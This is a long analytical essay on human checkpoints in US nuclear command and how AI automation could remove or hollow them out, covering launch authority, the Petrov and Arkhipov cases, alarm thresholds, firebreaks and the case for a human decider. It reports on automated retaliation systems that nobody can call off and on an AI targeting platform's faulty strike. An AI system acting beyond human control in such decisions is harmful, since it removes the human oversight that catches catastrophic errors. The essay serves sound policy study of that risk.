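Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for inspectors general to investigate. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that they also want an inquiry into a strike on Minab, Iran, in which an AI targeting platform reportedly relied on outdated geographical data. An investigation of the ship case could show why officials rechecked the intelligence. If a procedure required them to trace it before an armed boarding, the check worked as intended, though very late. If one officer just happened to be suspicious, the next false report might not be caught.

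## Officers who can stop the process, and what automation does to them

Officials caught the false report about the Chinese ship before the boarding. Many people also handle a nuclear order, and some of them could delay or stop it. But most of them may question only a small part of it, and the crews who would carry it out know almost nothing about why it was given.

### Who handles a nuclear order

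A checkpoint is a point in the decision chain where a person can stop, delay or question what passes through. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle 2025), a study of American launch authority, follows the process from the first alert to the missile crews. The table lists the checkpoints in that process roughly in order.

| Person | Task | What the person may question |
|---|---|---|
| Warning crew | Report an alert and a level of confidence | Whether the signal is a missile |
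| Senior officers in the warning conferences | Judge the threat and bring in the president | Whether it is an attack |
| Advisers | Brief the president | Anything, but the president need not consult them |
| Head of Strategic Command | Present the options and direct the forces | Whether the circumstances justify a strike, and whether it is lawful |
| Officers at the Pentagon command center | Confirm the president's identity, then encode and send the order | Whether the order is genuine, why it was given, and whether it is lawful |
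| ICBM crews | Verify the order and turn the launch keys | Whether the order is genuine |
| Submarine officers | Verify the order and launch | Whether the order is genuine |

The code on the president's card proves only that the caller is the president. The Congressional Research Service notes that military leaders must transmit and carry out the president's order.

The two-person rule, under which nobody handles or launches a nuclear weapon alone, applies only to people below the president. The president can order a launch without anyone else's approval. In an ICBM launch center, two officers verify the order separately and turn their keys at the same moment. A submarine launch reportedly takes four people: the captain and the navigation, missile and launch control officers.

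Even the missile crews have limited power to stop a launch by refusing. Five two-officer crews control each squadron of 50 ICBMs, and a launch needs the votes of only two crews. This rule keeps a single rogue crew from starting a war, but it also means a launch can go ahead when three crews refuse. To prevent it, at least one officer in each of four crews would have to refuse. An airborne command post can also launch the missiles if the underground launch centers are out of action.

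### The duty to refuse, and its limits

American service members must obey lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones. Refusing a lawful order can bring up to five years' confinement in peacetime and death in wartime, so an officer who refuses an order as unlawful risks these penalties if a court disagrees.

In practice, only a few senior people know enough to make that bet. A missile crew underground receives a short coded message that does not explain why the president wants the strike. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told the Senate that he and other senior leaders had to resolve legal doubts on the crews' behalf. He said crews must have "complete confidence" that others have applied the highest legal standards (Kehler, 2017, *Statement of General C. Robert Kehler*). He warned that conflicting signals could cause confusion or paralysis in the forces.

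If a president called the command center without warning and ordered a strike, Kehler would expect the officer in charge to ask what was happening and bring in senior advisers. He told Knight-Boyle that this officer should start by asking for more information, not by refusing. The Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal. Such consultation could be a check on a sudden first strike, when there is time to talk, but it is much less useful when missiles appear to be on their way.

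The law is also unsettled on whether the president needs approval from Congress to order a first strike. At the 2017 Senate hearing, the former Pentagon official Brian McKeon said that the president may defend against an attack but has no "carte blanche" to take the country to war. Kehler said the decision to use nuclear weapons was not up to Congress (Welna, 2017, *Senate Foreign Relations Committee Examines President's Ability To Order A Nuclear Strike*). An officer who refused a first strike because Congress had not approved it would be taking sides in that dispute.

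During a war, the legal grounds for refusing become even narrower. Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff official, told Knight-Boyle that a strike killing seven million Russian civilians could be proportionate if it saved 170 million Americans. He added that someone would have to show a lawyer that the strike would have that effect. If software produced both estimates, the legal case for the strike would depend on the software's output.

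The duty to refuse unlawful orders almost entirely excludes false alarms. When officers report an attack with high confidence and the president orders retaliation, the order is genuine and probably lawful on the facts as everyone understands them. If there are no missiles, the order is still a catastrophic mistake, and only someone who doubts the warning can stop it.

Senior officials have occasionally tried to add a checkpoint. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told officers in 1974 to check any nuclear order with him or Henry Kissinger, because he was worried about Richard Nixon's behavior. In the last days of Donald Trump's first term, General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, asked officers to call him if Trump gave such an order. Knight-Boyle points out that officers were not obliged to follow either instruction. Milley told Congress that he was in the chain of communication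 but not the chain of command.

### Major Hering's question

Harold Hering, an Air Force major who had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam, was training to be a missile launch officer in 1973. He recalls in Radiolab's *Nukes* (2017) that he was satisfied with the checks on the crews but found a "complete void" at the level where the order begins. He asked his instructor what checks there were on the president. He later wrote in a letter that he would turn his key if ordered, but with a conflict of conscience, because he could not know whether the order was justified.

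The Air Force took Hering out of training about six days before graduation. Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011) reports that the Air Force told him the answer to his question was beyond his "need to know". A board of inquiry recommended his discharge, and he eventually left the service and drove trucks. Most of this account comes from Hering and a journalist who dedicated a book to him, but the Air Force's response fits Kehler's view that crews must trust their superiors.

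The practical argument for that answer is that a crew with minutes to act can't assess the president's state of mind, and an enemy might hope that some crews would try. But if the Air Force expects crews to trust the order completely, it can't also count them as a check on the person who gives it, though they still protect against forged orders and rogue colleagues.

### Petrov and Arkhipov

Two Soviet officers are each widely credited with preventing a nuclear war. Both acted well, but the evidence does not support the simplest version of either story.

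Stanislav Petrov was the officer on duty during the Soviet false alarm of September 1983. Russian Nuclear Forces (2022), a project run by the analyst Pavel Podvig, praises him for telling his superiors that the alarm was false, but doubts that he prevented a war. The computer sent its alarm up the chain automatically, so Petrov could not have held it back. At least three command centers stood above him, and Podvig is certain that one of them would have recognized the mistake. He also argues that Soviet leaders would at most have issued a preliminary command to prepare the forces, and would not have launched until nuclear weapons exploded on Soviet territory.

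Petrov could therefore give his judgment at his checkpoint, but he had no veto. His judgment mattered because the system's designers were proud that computers, not people, assessed the signals. He also had unusual grounds for contradicting the computer. Russia Matters describes him as a software engineer who spent most of his time tuning the warning system's programs. An operator who only watched the screen might have had no reason to doubt the computer.

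Vasily Arkhipov was aboard the Soviet submarine B-59 on October 27, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, when American ships used practice depth charges to force it to the surface. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In the popular version of the story, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, wanted to fire the torpedo and Arkhipov refused to consent.

That version comes from Vadim Orlov, a radio intelligence officer on the submarine. Orlov's own text, printed in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002), is less clear-cut. In it, Savitsky raged about sinking the Americans, then controlled himself and decided to surface after consulting Arkhipov and the political officer. This account is also disputed. Burr and Blanton report in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2002) that the other submarine commanders did not believe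 Savitsky would have ordered the torpedo made ready.

In later accounts, the most dangerous moment came after the submarine had surfaced. According to the historian Serhii Plokhy, an American plane dropped incendiary devices to light the scene for its cameras. Savitsky took this for an attack and rushed below, ordering his crew to prepare the torpedoes. A signals officer got stuck in the hatch behind him. Arkhipov, still outside, saw the Americans signaling an apology and canceled the order. The National Security Archive (2022) gives a similar version from another submarine's captain, but notes that none of these witnesses saw the exchange on the tower. In his only known public account, Arkhipov left out his own part.

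Arkhipov may not have had a formal veto. Peace News says that Savitsky needed the consent of two other officers to fire, but on a sister submarine, the officer guarding the nuclear torpedo told his captain that nobody could arm it without permission from headquarters. If Plokhy's version is right, a vote mattered less than where Arkhipov was standing, because he could see the signal lamp and Savitsky could not.

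### How much another person adds

Suppose, for illustration, that each person in the chain has a 30% chance of stopping a mistaken order, and that they judge independently. A mistaken order would get past two people 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and past four people 24% of the time (0.7⁴).

People also fail to carry out valid orders, because they doubt them, make errors or are already dead. If each person fails 2% of the time, two people carry out a valid order about 96% of the time and four do so about 92% of the time. Going from two people to four stops 25 more of every hundred mistaken orders, but also four more of every hundred valid ones.

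Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, calls the underlying problem the "always/never dilemma". He told the Senate that deterrence requires a country to always be able to use its weapons, even after a devastating attack, while safety requires that nobody ever use them by accident or without authority (Feaver 2017, *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*). Measures that help with one tend to hurt the other.

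Feaver's "never" covers accidents and unauthorized use. A president's order to retaliate against a false alarm is neither, so a command system could meet both of Feaver's standards and still start a war by mistake. The 30% in the example is meant to include that danger too.

The benefit of extra people depends heavily on whether they think independently. If four people all reach the same judgment on a share *c* of occasions, and judge separately the rest of the time, the chance that a mistaken order gets through is:

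*c* × 0.7 + (1 − *c*) × 0.7⁴

When *c* is one half, the figure is 47%, so the four are only slightly more effective as a check than two independent people. When *c* is one, they are no more effective than one person.

| People in the chain | Mistaken order gets through | Valid order gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Four, independent | 24% | 92% |
| Two, independent | 49% | 96% |
| Four who judge alike half the time | 47% | 95% |
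| Four who always judge alike | 70% | 98% |
| Two independent, plus two who can't tell a mistaken order from a valid one | 47% | 92% |

Militaries have reasons to want people who judge alike, because such people carry out valid orders more reliably, and selection helps produce them. Slate reports that in Hering's day the Air Force meant to weed out trainees who asked questions. *Midshipman, Then Pacifist* (Vitello, 2011) describes a psychological exam that asked a 2008 Naval Academy graduate whether he would launch a nuclear missile if ordered. A navy can hardly staff its submarines with people who answer no, but screening them out leaves officers who have all given the same answer to the question that a checkpoint is supposed to raise.

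The last row of the table describes people like the missile crews, who have no information about the reasons for an order. Each of them fails to carry out 2% of orders, whether mistaken or valid. They reduce the reliability of the chain as much as informed people would, but stop almost no mistakes. To catch mistaken orders, a military should put the people who might question them in the warning centers and conferences, where the information is available.

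Another weakness of refusal near the end of the chain is that other crews may not refuse. Suppose ten submarines receive a mistaken order, and each needs four officers to carry it out. If each officer has a 30% chance of refusing, which is generous given how little they know, about two submarines would fire on average, and the chance that at least one would is 94%. With the same officers in the five ICBM crews, the voting rule would let a mistaken order through about 80% of the time. One informed officer at the command center could stop the order for the whole force.

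### How automation removes a checkpoint or empties it

Automation can remove a checkpoint by having a machine take over the officer's task. Even if the officer stays, the checkpoint is ineffective when automation leaves them no basis for judging whether to stop the process.

Automation can almost accidentally remove an officer's chance to question an order, because that chance often comes with a routine job. At the Pentagon command center, officers check the president's code and convert the order into a message for the crews. Software could do both faster and with fewer mistakes. But the officer who checks the code can also ask why the president is calling, and Kehler relies on that conversation to catch an unprompted order. If the president's device sent a verified order straight to the forces, software would still check the code, but no officer would have that conversation with the president.

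No American official has proposed such a device in public. Major General Ty Neuman described a more limited use of AI at the 2025 conference. According to TWZ, he wanted it to find the fastest and most secure path for a message from the decision-maker to the "shooter". That is mostly a technical task, and a person probably could not do it well with signals going in a hundred directions. The job he left for people, checking the data, is more concerning because an officer who did only that could pass on a mistake that had been transmitted perfectly.

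At the same event, Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara told the public not to worry, because the president would always make the decision, but that promise doesn't cover the other posts in the table.

Cutting staff has a similar effect. When one operator with a program replaces three analysts, the program may well be more accurate, but there are two fewer people who could object. *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists the role of humans and the degree to which AI becomes a single point of failure among the main factors in nuclear risk. The two are connected, since a program becomes a single point of failure when nobody is left who would notice its errors.

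A shared display can undermine several checkpoints at once. If the warning crew, the conference and the president's advisers all see the same score from the same program, their agreement is little evidence that the attack is real. They are close to the four people in the table who always judge alike. Falcone and colleagues compare safeguards to a stack of Swiss cheese slices, which works only if the holes do not line up. A shared source of information makes them more likely to line up.

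In the story about the Colorado warning operator, new machine-learning tools have cut off his access to the raw sensor data. His post would look the same on an organization chart, but he can no longer check when he suspects a mistake, and he ends up asking himself who he is to question the machine.

Lack of practice makes this worse. Falcone and colleagues expect operators to overrate a program that has never had a real attack to detect. Petrov knew the Soviet software because he had worked on it. An operator who has seen a program be right for five years, and has never had to assess a signal without it, has less basis for questioning its answer.

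Automation can also strengthen a checkpoint. Feaver wants better communications so that a president can reach every relevant adviser even in the worst conditions. Software that kept those links open would bring more people into the decision. A program could show a missile crew why the president had ordered a strike, though the crew would have to trust what the program showed them.

### Fewer hands or more

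Speed is the usual argument for keeping the chain short. The command center could send an order about a minute after the president gives it, and ICBMs could leave their silos two minutes after crews receive it. Each additional person who must consent would use some of the little time available. An enemy could also kill that person or cut them off, and an enemy who thought the chain would break might be more tempted to strike first.

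People in the chain can also misuse their position. Bruce Blair, a missile officer in the Nixon years, later said he had worked out how to launch his missiles without authorization. Isolated crews may misjudge what is happening. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, concluded that bad communications and failing equipment might more than once have led Soviet commanders in 1962 to consider using nuclear weapons. These are good reasons to give few people the power to launch, but they count much less against giving people the power to stop a launch, because someone with only that power cannot start a war alone.

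The objection to a wider power to say no is that it could let unelected officials overrule an elected president. It could also be slow and legally confusing. Kehler told the same Senate hearing that "when we come up with fixes, we create other problems," The Cipher Brief reported.

Feaver argues for keeping people in the chain because, although they bring risks, they can also reduce them. He told the senators that engineers had been able for decades to build a system with no humans in the launch sequence, but that every generation of leaders had understood how foolhardy that would be. He thinks the best reforms would give people more time to deliberate without making the weapons unusable.

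When no attack is under way, the arguments from speed and survival are much weaker. The security scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman have proposed that the secretary of defense certify that a president's order is valid and the attorney general certify that it is legal, except "under conditions of enemy attack." This would add two people to the chain who could find out the reasons for an order. But both work for the president, so their judgment might not be very independent.

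The exception is hard to avoid, but it doesn't protect against false alarms. Knight-Boyle asks how officials would determine that an enemy attack was under way. In a missile alert, they would have to rely on the warning system. If software falsely reported an attack and the officers accepted the report, that error would both prompt the president's order and remove the requirement for anyone else to approve the order.

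## Control built in beforehand and control in the moment

Betts and Waxman allow an exception for enemy attack. Officials would write this rule in peacetime and apply it in a crisis based on a machine's report. People control many machines in a similar way, by setting a limit in advance that the machine keeps to when nobody is there to intervene. This is control by design. Officers at the checkpoints have control in the moment, because they can see what is happening and step in.

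An elevator has both built-in control and control in the moment. Engineers fit a brake that grips the rails if the car moves too fast, and passengers can press a button to stop the car. The brake works whether or not anyone has noticed the danger, but it reacts only to speed. It won't engage if a passenger's coat is caught in the door while the car is moving at normal speed, so the passenger needs the button.

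A government that automated its warning system could argue that people still controlled it because people had chosen its limits. The strength of that argument depends on which errors the limits can catch.

### Locks that check a code

In 1960 members of a congressional committee toured NATO bases in Europe and found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft, with little more than a lone American sentry to stop the allies from using them. Two years later President Kennedy ordered coded locks for the weapons assigned to NATO. These locks, called permissive action links, are built into the weapon and prevent arming until someone enters the right code. Early models worked much like combination locks. Later ones take longer codes and can disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts.

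A permissive action link is a coded lock that stops the people guarding a nuclear weapon from using it on their own, and it protects well against thieves and rogue officers. This restriction is set in advance, but the decision to release the code is made later, so the lock doesn't protect against a president's mistake. If a president orders retaliation against a false alarm, the code goes out and the lock opens.

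The value of coded locks also depends on who manages the codes. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, said that the Air Force for years kept the unlock code for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros so that it could never delay a launch. The Air Force denies this. Such a code would be an easy way to defeat the control without removing the lock.

Some devices need no code and can prevent accidental arming more reliably than any sentry could. For example, a sensor in a warhead can prevent arming until it detects the forces of a real missile flight, so a warhead that falls off a truck should not explode.

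### An alarm threshold is a policy choice

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes today's early-warning systems as semi-automated. Somebody still has to choose the threshold at which the software raises an alert. A threshold low enough to catch faint missiles also triggers false alarms over wildfires and sunlit clouds, and raising it to avoid those alarms causes the software to miss some missiles.

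Suppose a program gives every suspicious heat source a score. Harmless sources average 20 points and real missiles average 80, and each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The satellites detect 10,000 harmless sources a year and, on average, one hostile missile a century. These numbers are invented, but any warning system faces the same trade-off.

| Alarm threshold | Missiles missed | False alarms | Best of the four if missing a missile is this many times as bad as a false alarm |
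|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 in 32,000 | 228 a year | More than 16 million |
| 50 | 1 in 740 | 13 or 14 a year | 62,000 to 16 million |
| 60 | 1 in 44 | 1 every 3 years | 230 to 62,000 |
| 70 | 1 in 6 | 1 every 350 years | Less than 230 |

The last column comes from adding up the expected harm in a year. If missing a missile is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, a threshold of 60 is best, with a total of about 0.5, compared with 13.5 at 50 and 1.6 at 70.

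Engineers can estimate the error rates, but they can't say how bad each error would be, which depends partly on what an alarm sets in motion. If an alarm only makes a crew look at the raw data, a false one takes a minute of their time, so a low threshold makes sense. A false alarm is far more dangerous if it puts the president on the phone with a strike plan open. Missing a missile is less serious for a country that can still retaliate after it lands.

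The choice of threshold also depends on which attack a government fears most. Even at a threshold of 70, the program would detect most of the missiles in an attack by hundreds, but it would miss a single missile aimed at the capital one time in six. Choosing between 60 and 70 therefore means weighing the danger of a small surprise attack against the danger of starting a war by mistake. A better sensor would reduce both errors, but somebody would still have to choose a threshold.

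The actual American settings are secret. In any system like this, the engineers who tune the software could easily end up choosing the setting, and a commander could approve it without asking what it implied. Something like this may have happened when war planners apparently exceeded the standard that Eisenhower had set for SIOP-62. A more accountable procedure would have the engineers present the error rates to the defense secretary, who would choose the setting and sign for it. Every new president would then hear the result before any crisis. A president who knows that the system gives a false alarm every three years has reason to be more skeptical of an alarm than one who believes it gives a false alarm every 350 years.

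The approval should cover the error rates as well as the threshold. If a commander lowered the threshold from 60 to 50 during a crisis, false alarms would rise from one every three years to more than one a month. With machine learning, the rates can change even if no one touches the threshold. After retraining, a program might give the same cloud 62 points instead of 55, and the cloud would then set off an alarm.

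### A second sensor, and a training tape

Requiring a second sensor is another built-in limit, and in this example it has little downside. If two sensors with independent errors must both score a source above 60, they miss 4.5% of missiles instead of 2.3%, but false alarms fall from one every three years to one every 100,000 years.

An accident in November 1979 showed why it matters where the rule operates. Someone loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer, and the displays showed a large Soviet attack. Herbert Lin thinks an AI program combining the sensor data would almost certainly have reported a real attack, because a realistic tape supplies all the data that a real attack would produce (*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin, 2025). He concludes that the decision needed someone who could look beyond the sensor data.

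Officers exposed the mistake by checking with the radar and satellite sites, which had detected nothing. The false data had come from a tape and entered the system after the sensors. A rule requiring a second sensor to confirm the warning would have caught the error if an officer applied it by calling each site, but not if the computer applied it, because the tape could imitate both sensors.

If an attack or a power failure disabled the radars, no warning could satisfy a strict rule. Designers can let someone waive the rule, but then the outcome again depends on a person's judgment in the moment.

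### Firebreaks

In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball (2026) uses "firebreaks" to mean automated barriers in command systems that would block any step leading to nuclear use or escalation unless a human approved it. A firebreak is literally a strip of cleared land that keeps a wildfire from spreading.

Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang had already described a simple version in the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024). They would separate early-warning systems from the systems that authorize nuclear use and require a person to carry information from one to the other. With no connection between the two, the warning software cannot pass a recommendation to a launch system, however badly it malfunctions. Engineers can verify the separation by inspecting the hardware and the network, without understanding how the warning program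 reaches its conclusions.

The association is now working on a longer list with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, a university research group in California, and the European Leadership Network, a London think tank. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* says the Carnegie Corporation of New York is funding the project and calls earlier recommendations on the subject "tentative and scattershot." The partners plan to list specific policies, test them in tabletop exercises on the American system, and then ask experts on other nuclear-armed states whether they would work there. Neither that page nor the Arms Control Association's *Firebreaks* lists the policies.

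Kimball, who runs the association, gives two examples in his speech. He says that AI used in warning and launch systems should have no physical connection to launch authority, and that nobody should use AI-assisted software to select targets for nuclear war plans or to choose new ones during a nuclear conflict. He credits Liang, the project's coordinator, with research for the speech.

The second would be much harder to enforce, because an inspector can find a cable but "AI-assisted" has no clear boundary. If a program spots a missile garage in a satellite image and a planner adds the garage to the target list, the program has helped to select a target. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarizes a meeting of more than 60 specialists, warns of "function creep", in which people adopt a tool for a safe purpose and gradually use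 it for more sensitive work. Its policy options include air-gapped systems (computers with no connection to outside networks) and clear limits on AI in launch-related functions.

Some of that drift may have already begun. Kimball quotes Richard Correll, the current head of Strategic Command, who told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" and help interpret large streams of data. But Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, say the Pentagon is clearly giving nuclear uses of AI lower priority than planning, intelligence and office work. If they are right, there is still time to design the barriers before commanders come to depend on the connections those barriers would cut. Klare and Liang want the current modernization of nuclear command systems to preserve the old systems' layers of human oversight and leave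 out unnecessary software functions, which could fail in new ways.

Even a perfect gap between two computers can't stop a person from carrying a mistaken conclusion across it. If an officer reads "attack, 97%" on one screen and types it into the other, the software has launched nothing, but its conclusion has crossed the gap unchanged. *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026) covers a September 2026 association event where Shanahan said the most serious risks might come from AI that shapes what commanders believe and speeds up their decisions, not from AI with authority over weapons. The gap keeps a malfunction from causing a launch by itself, but the officer needs independent evidence and permission to refuse in order to stop a mistaken belief.

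Analysts also disagree over whether firebreaks require a treaty. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for cooperative agreements that turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. Lin thinks countries could not verify such agreements, because inspectors can't tell what a computer does without seeing the code it is actually running, and a government could easily disguise the code's purpose. His objection does not apply to firebreaks that a country builds for its own protection. Such a firebreak would make the United States safer from an error in its own warning software even if Russia built nothing similar.

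### Forces that can wait

Alert posture is also control by design. It covers how ready a country's forces are to launch and when the country plans to use them. It can give a leader far more time to decide than faster software could, because a president who plans to wait for incoming missiles to land does not have to decide while they are in flight.

Lin uses nuclear posture to argue that assessing the risk of AI in a command system requires looking at the weapons the system commands. Without vulnerable missiles in silos, a country would have less reason to launch on warning, and an AI program's false alarm would be less dangerous. He does not say whether the United States should give up its silos. Kimball wants all nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation.

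Britain keeps one missile submarine on patrol, normally at several days' notice to fire. American silo missiles can launch within minutes of an order, so the British arrangement gives more protection against haste. But British submarines reportedly lack a lock that needs a code from London, so their crews could physically launch without a code. The coded controls on American silo missiles give more protection against an unauthorized launch by the crew.

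One of the specialists at the Federation's meeting argued that delay can calm a crisis, because diplomacy and other human contacts move more slowly and with more restraint than automated ones. Most militaries, however, want AI so that they can act faster.

Waiting has risks too. An enemy might be tempted to destroy the silos. A country that had taken its forces off alert might also rush to restore them in a crisis, and a rival could mistake this for preparation to attack. Waiting also works only if enough weapons would survive an attack. Lin and Shanahan both worry that AI and better sensors could help an enemy find submarines. Klare and Liang think mobile missile launchers on land may become vulnerable sooner, as swarms of drones search for them. A country that lost confidence in its hidden forces might respond by putting more warheads on missiles it could launch on warning. AI in one country's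 surveillance could then take away the time another country had built into its posture, even if neither used AI in its own nuclear command system.

Posture is at least partly visible from outside. Satellites can observe silos and submarine construction, as Lin notes, while AI development goes on indoors. A rival could confirm that a country had destroyed its silos, but not that its president intended to wait.

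### Can early rules do the whole job?

Built-in limits have the same advantages as war plans drawn up in peacetime, and engineers can also test the limits thousands of times. The limits apply equally at three in the morning and in the middle of a war. For narrow physical conditions, such as whether someone has entered the right code, a device is better than a guard's judgment.

It works there because designers can specify exactly what must not happen and build something that detects it. They cannot do the same for a false alarm, because the rule would have to rely on the sensors and software that might be wrong.

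Designers also have to imagine the situation in advance. Klare and Liang describe a warning program trained on thousands of simulated surprise attacks. It might treat a conventional strike, or a single nuclear explosion meant as a demonstration, as the start of an all-out attack, even if every threshold was right for the simulated attacks. An officer might misjudge the situation too, but could at least notice that it was a different kind of war.

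Machine learning makes limits harder to write. In conventional software, a reviewer can find the line that tells the computer when to raise an alert. A learned program has a vast set of numbers instead, which Lin points out people generally cannot turn into understandable rules. Shanahan expects that enforcing prohibitions on advanced AI agents will be far harder than directing them to particular tasks.

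Engineers can still put limits around a program they do not understand. They can keep it disconnected from other systems, restrict which commands it may send, or have an independent device that can stop it. Lin considers an AI application less risky if people can separate it from the rest of the system and keep working when it fails, and if some independent mechanism can catch its worst failures. These limits cannot stop the program's reports from misleading people, since a wrong report can look exactly like a right one.

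Design can make a person's judgment in the moment possible or useless, but it can't replace that judgment. The elevator passenger can press the stop button only because an engineer put it there. Similarly, an officer can question an alarm only if the designers kept the raw data available, and a president can wait only if enough of the force will survive an attack. These design choices can go wrong unnoticed as systems change, so the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) calls for new safety reviews in every nuclear-armed country.

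Some strategists see an advantage in removing control in the moment altogether. Soviet leaders could reportedly switch on the Perimeter system, or "dead hand", in a crisis, and it would then monitor for signs of nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the high command. Accounts differ on whether it could then launch by itself or would pass the decision to officers in a bunker.

*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) argues that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. An enemy may doubt that a leader would order retaliation, but has less reason to doubt a machine that nobody can call off. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* nevertheless advises against using AI for automated retaliation because the risk is too high. The threat is credible only to the extent that people cannot intervene,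 so making it more credible also makes it harder to stop a launch after a false alarm.

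## Why nuclear use should require a human decider

If a machine that nobody can call off makes nuclear threats more credible, anyone who wants to keep the president in charge has to explain why the president should still be able to hesitate. People who agree that a human should decide often have quite different reasons, and only some of them would be satisfied with a president signing off on a machine's conclusion.

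### People and machines make different mistakes

The most practical reason is that people can catch errors that a machine misses, as Petrov did in 1983. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, argues that a nuclear crisis is an especially bad setting for software. A computer was already the world champion at the board game Go, he notes, but both players in Go can see every stone. In a crisis, an enemy has every reason to have planted false data, and the fighting may then destroy the satellites and communication links that supply the rest of the data.

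O'Brien admits that people would struggle with this too, and AI has improved a great deal since 2019. But *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, a June 2026 commentary in AI Frontiers, still counts manipulated inputs and the lack of training data from nuclear wars as barriers.

People can also fail badly at piecing evidence together. In 1962 American intelligence had photographs of a Soviet cargo ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, loading at a naval base that stored nuclear warheads and later unloading in Cuba. According to O'Brien, analysts connected the photographs only in January 1963, after the missile crisis. During the crisis, American commanders had been planning to bomb and invade the island. O'Brien wants software to help analysts make such connections, but not to make the decision.

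Human errors can also get into software. A Soviet program called VRYAN estimated the risk of an American first strike, but officials gave it selective data that tended to confirm their fears. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports that this bias contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviets raised the readiness of their nuclear forces during a NATO exercise.

A person can be a useful check on a program even if the person is less accurate. Suppose a program mistakes a false alarm for an attack once in 100 cases, and an officer does so once in 20. If either can stop the process, and they err for unrelated reasons, a false alarm gets past both only once in 2,000 cases. The drawback is that the officer also dismisses some real attacks, say one in 20.

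If the program improves until it is wrong only once in a million cases, the officer still dismisses one real attack in 20 but prevents hardly any mistakes. At some point the check may do more harm than good. It is even less useful if the officer sees only the program's conclusion.

### Blame, moral judgment and consent

Another reason for a human decider, which does not depend on accuracy, is that somebody must answer for the deaths. O'Brien quotes a warning in a 1970s IBM training document that "a computer can never be held accountable" and so must never make a management decision. Shanahan quotes General Cotton, who likewise mentioned the "accountability vested in humans" in his testimony to Congress.

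In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that nobody can fight a war justly unless someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. If an autonomous weapon makes its own choices, its programmers could not have predicted them, its commander did not control them, and punishing the machine would be meaningless. Philosophers call the result a responsibility gap.

The responsibility gap is less obvious in the nuclear case. If a president chose a machine's responses in advance and switched it on, any survivors would know whom to blame. But accountability is most useful before a launch, when it gives leaders who will have to defend the decision a reason to question the alarm. Leaders who only approved a general rule two years earlier have no such reason. Blame is also fair only if the person had some control. A president who approves a machine's conclusion after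 four minutes is easy to blame, but by Sparrow's standard may be little more responsible than the programmers.

Another view is that killing on this scale is a moral act, so only someone capable of moral judgment should perform it. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams see many uses for AI in nuclear deterrence, but in a passage that Schwartz and Horowitz quote, they insist that "accountable humans make the moral and ethical calculus" before any nuclear use. Herbert Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, says that wisdom, compassion and mercy have a place in the decision, and that people with no real fear of nuclear war are probably the wrong people to make it. He leaves open whether computers might one day have such traits, but sees little progress toward that.

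In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984), the philosopher David Lewis raises an uncomfortable objection. He imagines missile crews who would retaliate even when it could achieve nothing but revenge, mostly against people who never chose the war. Their readiness to retaliate protects their country, but it is also a readiness to commit a massacre. A country that insists on human retaliators has to find or train such people. A machine would free them from that role but would not protect the victims, and a crew member who is willing in peacetime may still refuse when ordered to launch.

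A further reason is political. Elaine Scarry, a Harvard professor, argues in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that nuclear weapons take away citizens' consent to war. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and a conventional war also needs many people willing to fight it, but a president can order a nuclear strike alone. The current American system already fails by her standard, even though a human decides.

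Congress could not vote while missiles were in the air, but it could debate and approve a list of automatic responses in peacetime. That might give an automated system more democratic backing than a president's choice in a bunker. Legislators would, however, be consenting to any war the sensors might report, without knowing who had attacked or why. A purely legal version of the argument is much easier to satisfy. AI Frontiers notes that China's rules reserve launch authority for the chairman of the Central Military Commission. Under such rules, the chairman's signature makes an order lawful even if the chairman knows almost nothing about the situation.

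### Reluctance, and who benefits from it

People may also hold back because they are horrified by what they are about to do. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, point out that "computers do not care" whether a nuclear strike would be irrational or do enormous harm, unless someone programs them to take that into account.

Human reluctance is not very reliable, though. About two-thirds of the people who played the president in Weiner and Kütt's simulation chose to launch. The language models that Jensen and colleagues tested selected nuclear use in less than 2% of their answers about escalation. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but they make it hard to claim that only humans show restraint. Designers could build caution into a launch system, but they would have to specify beforehand what should prevent a launch, whereas a person can be appalled by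 something nobody foresaw. And the third of players who refused to launch were still more of a check than a machine set to retaliate every time.

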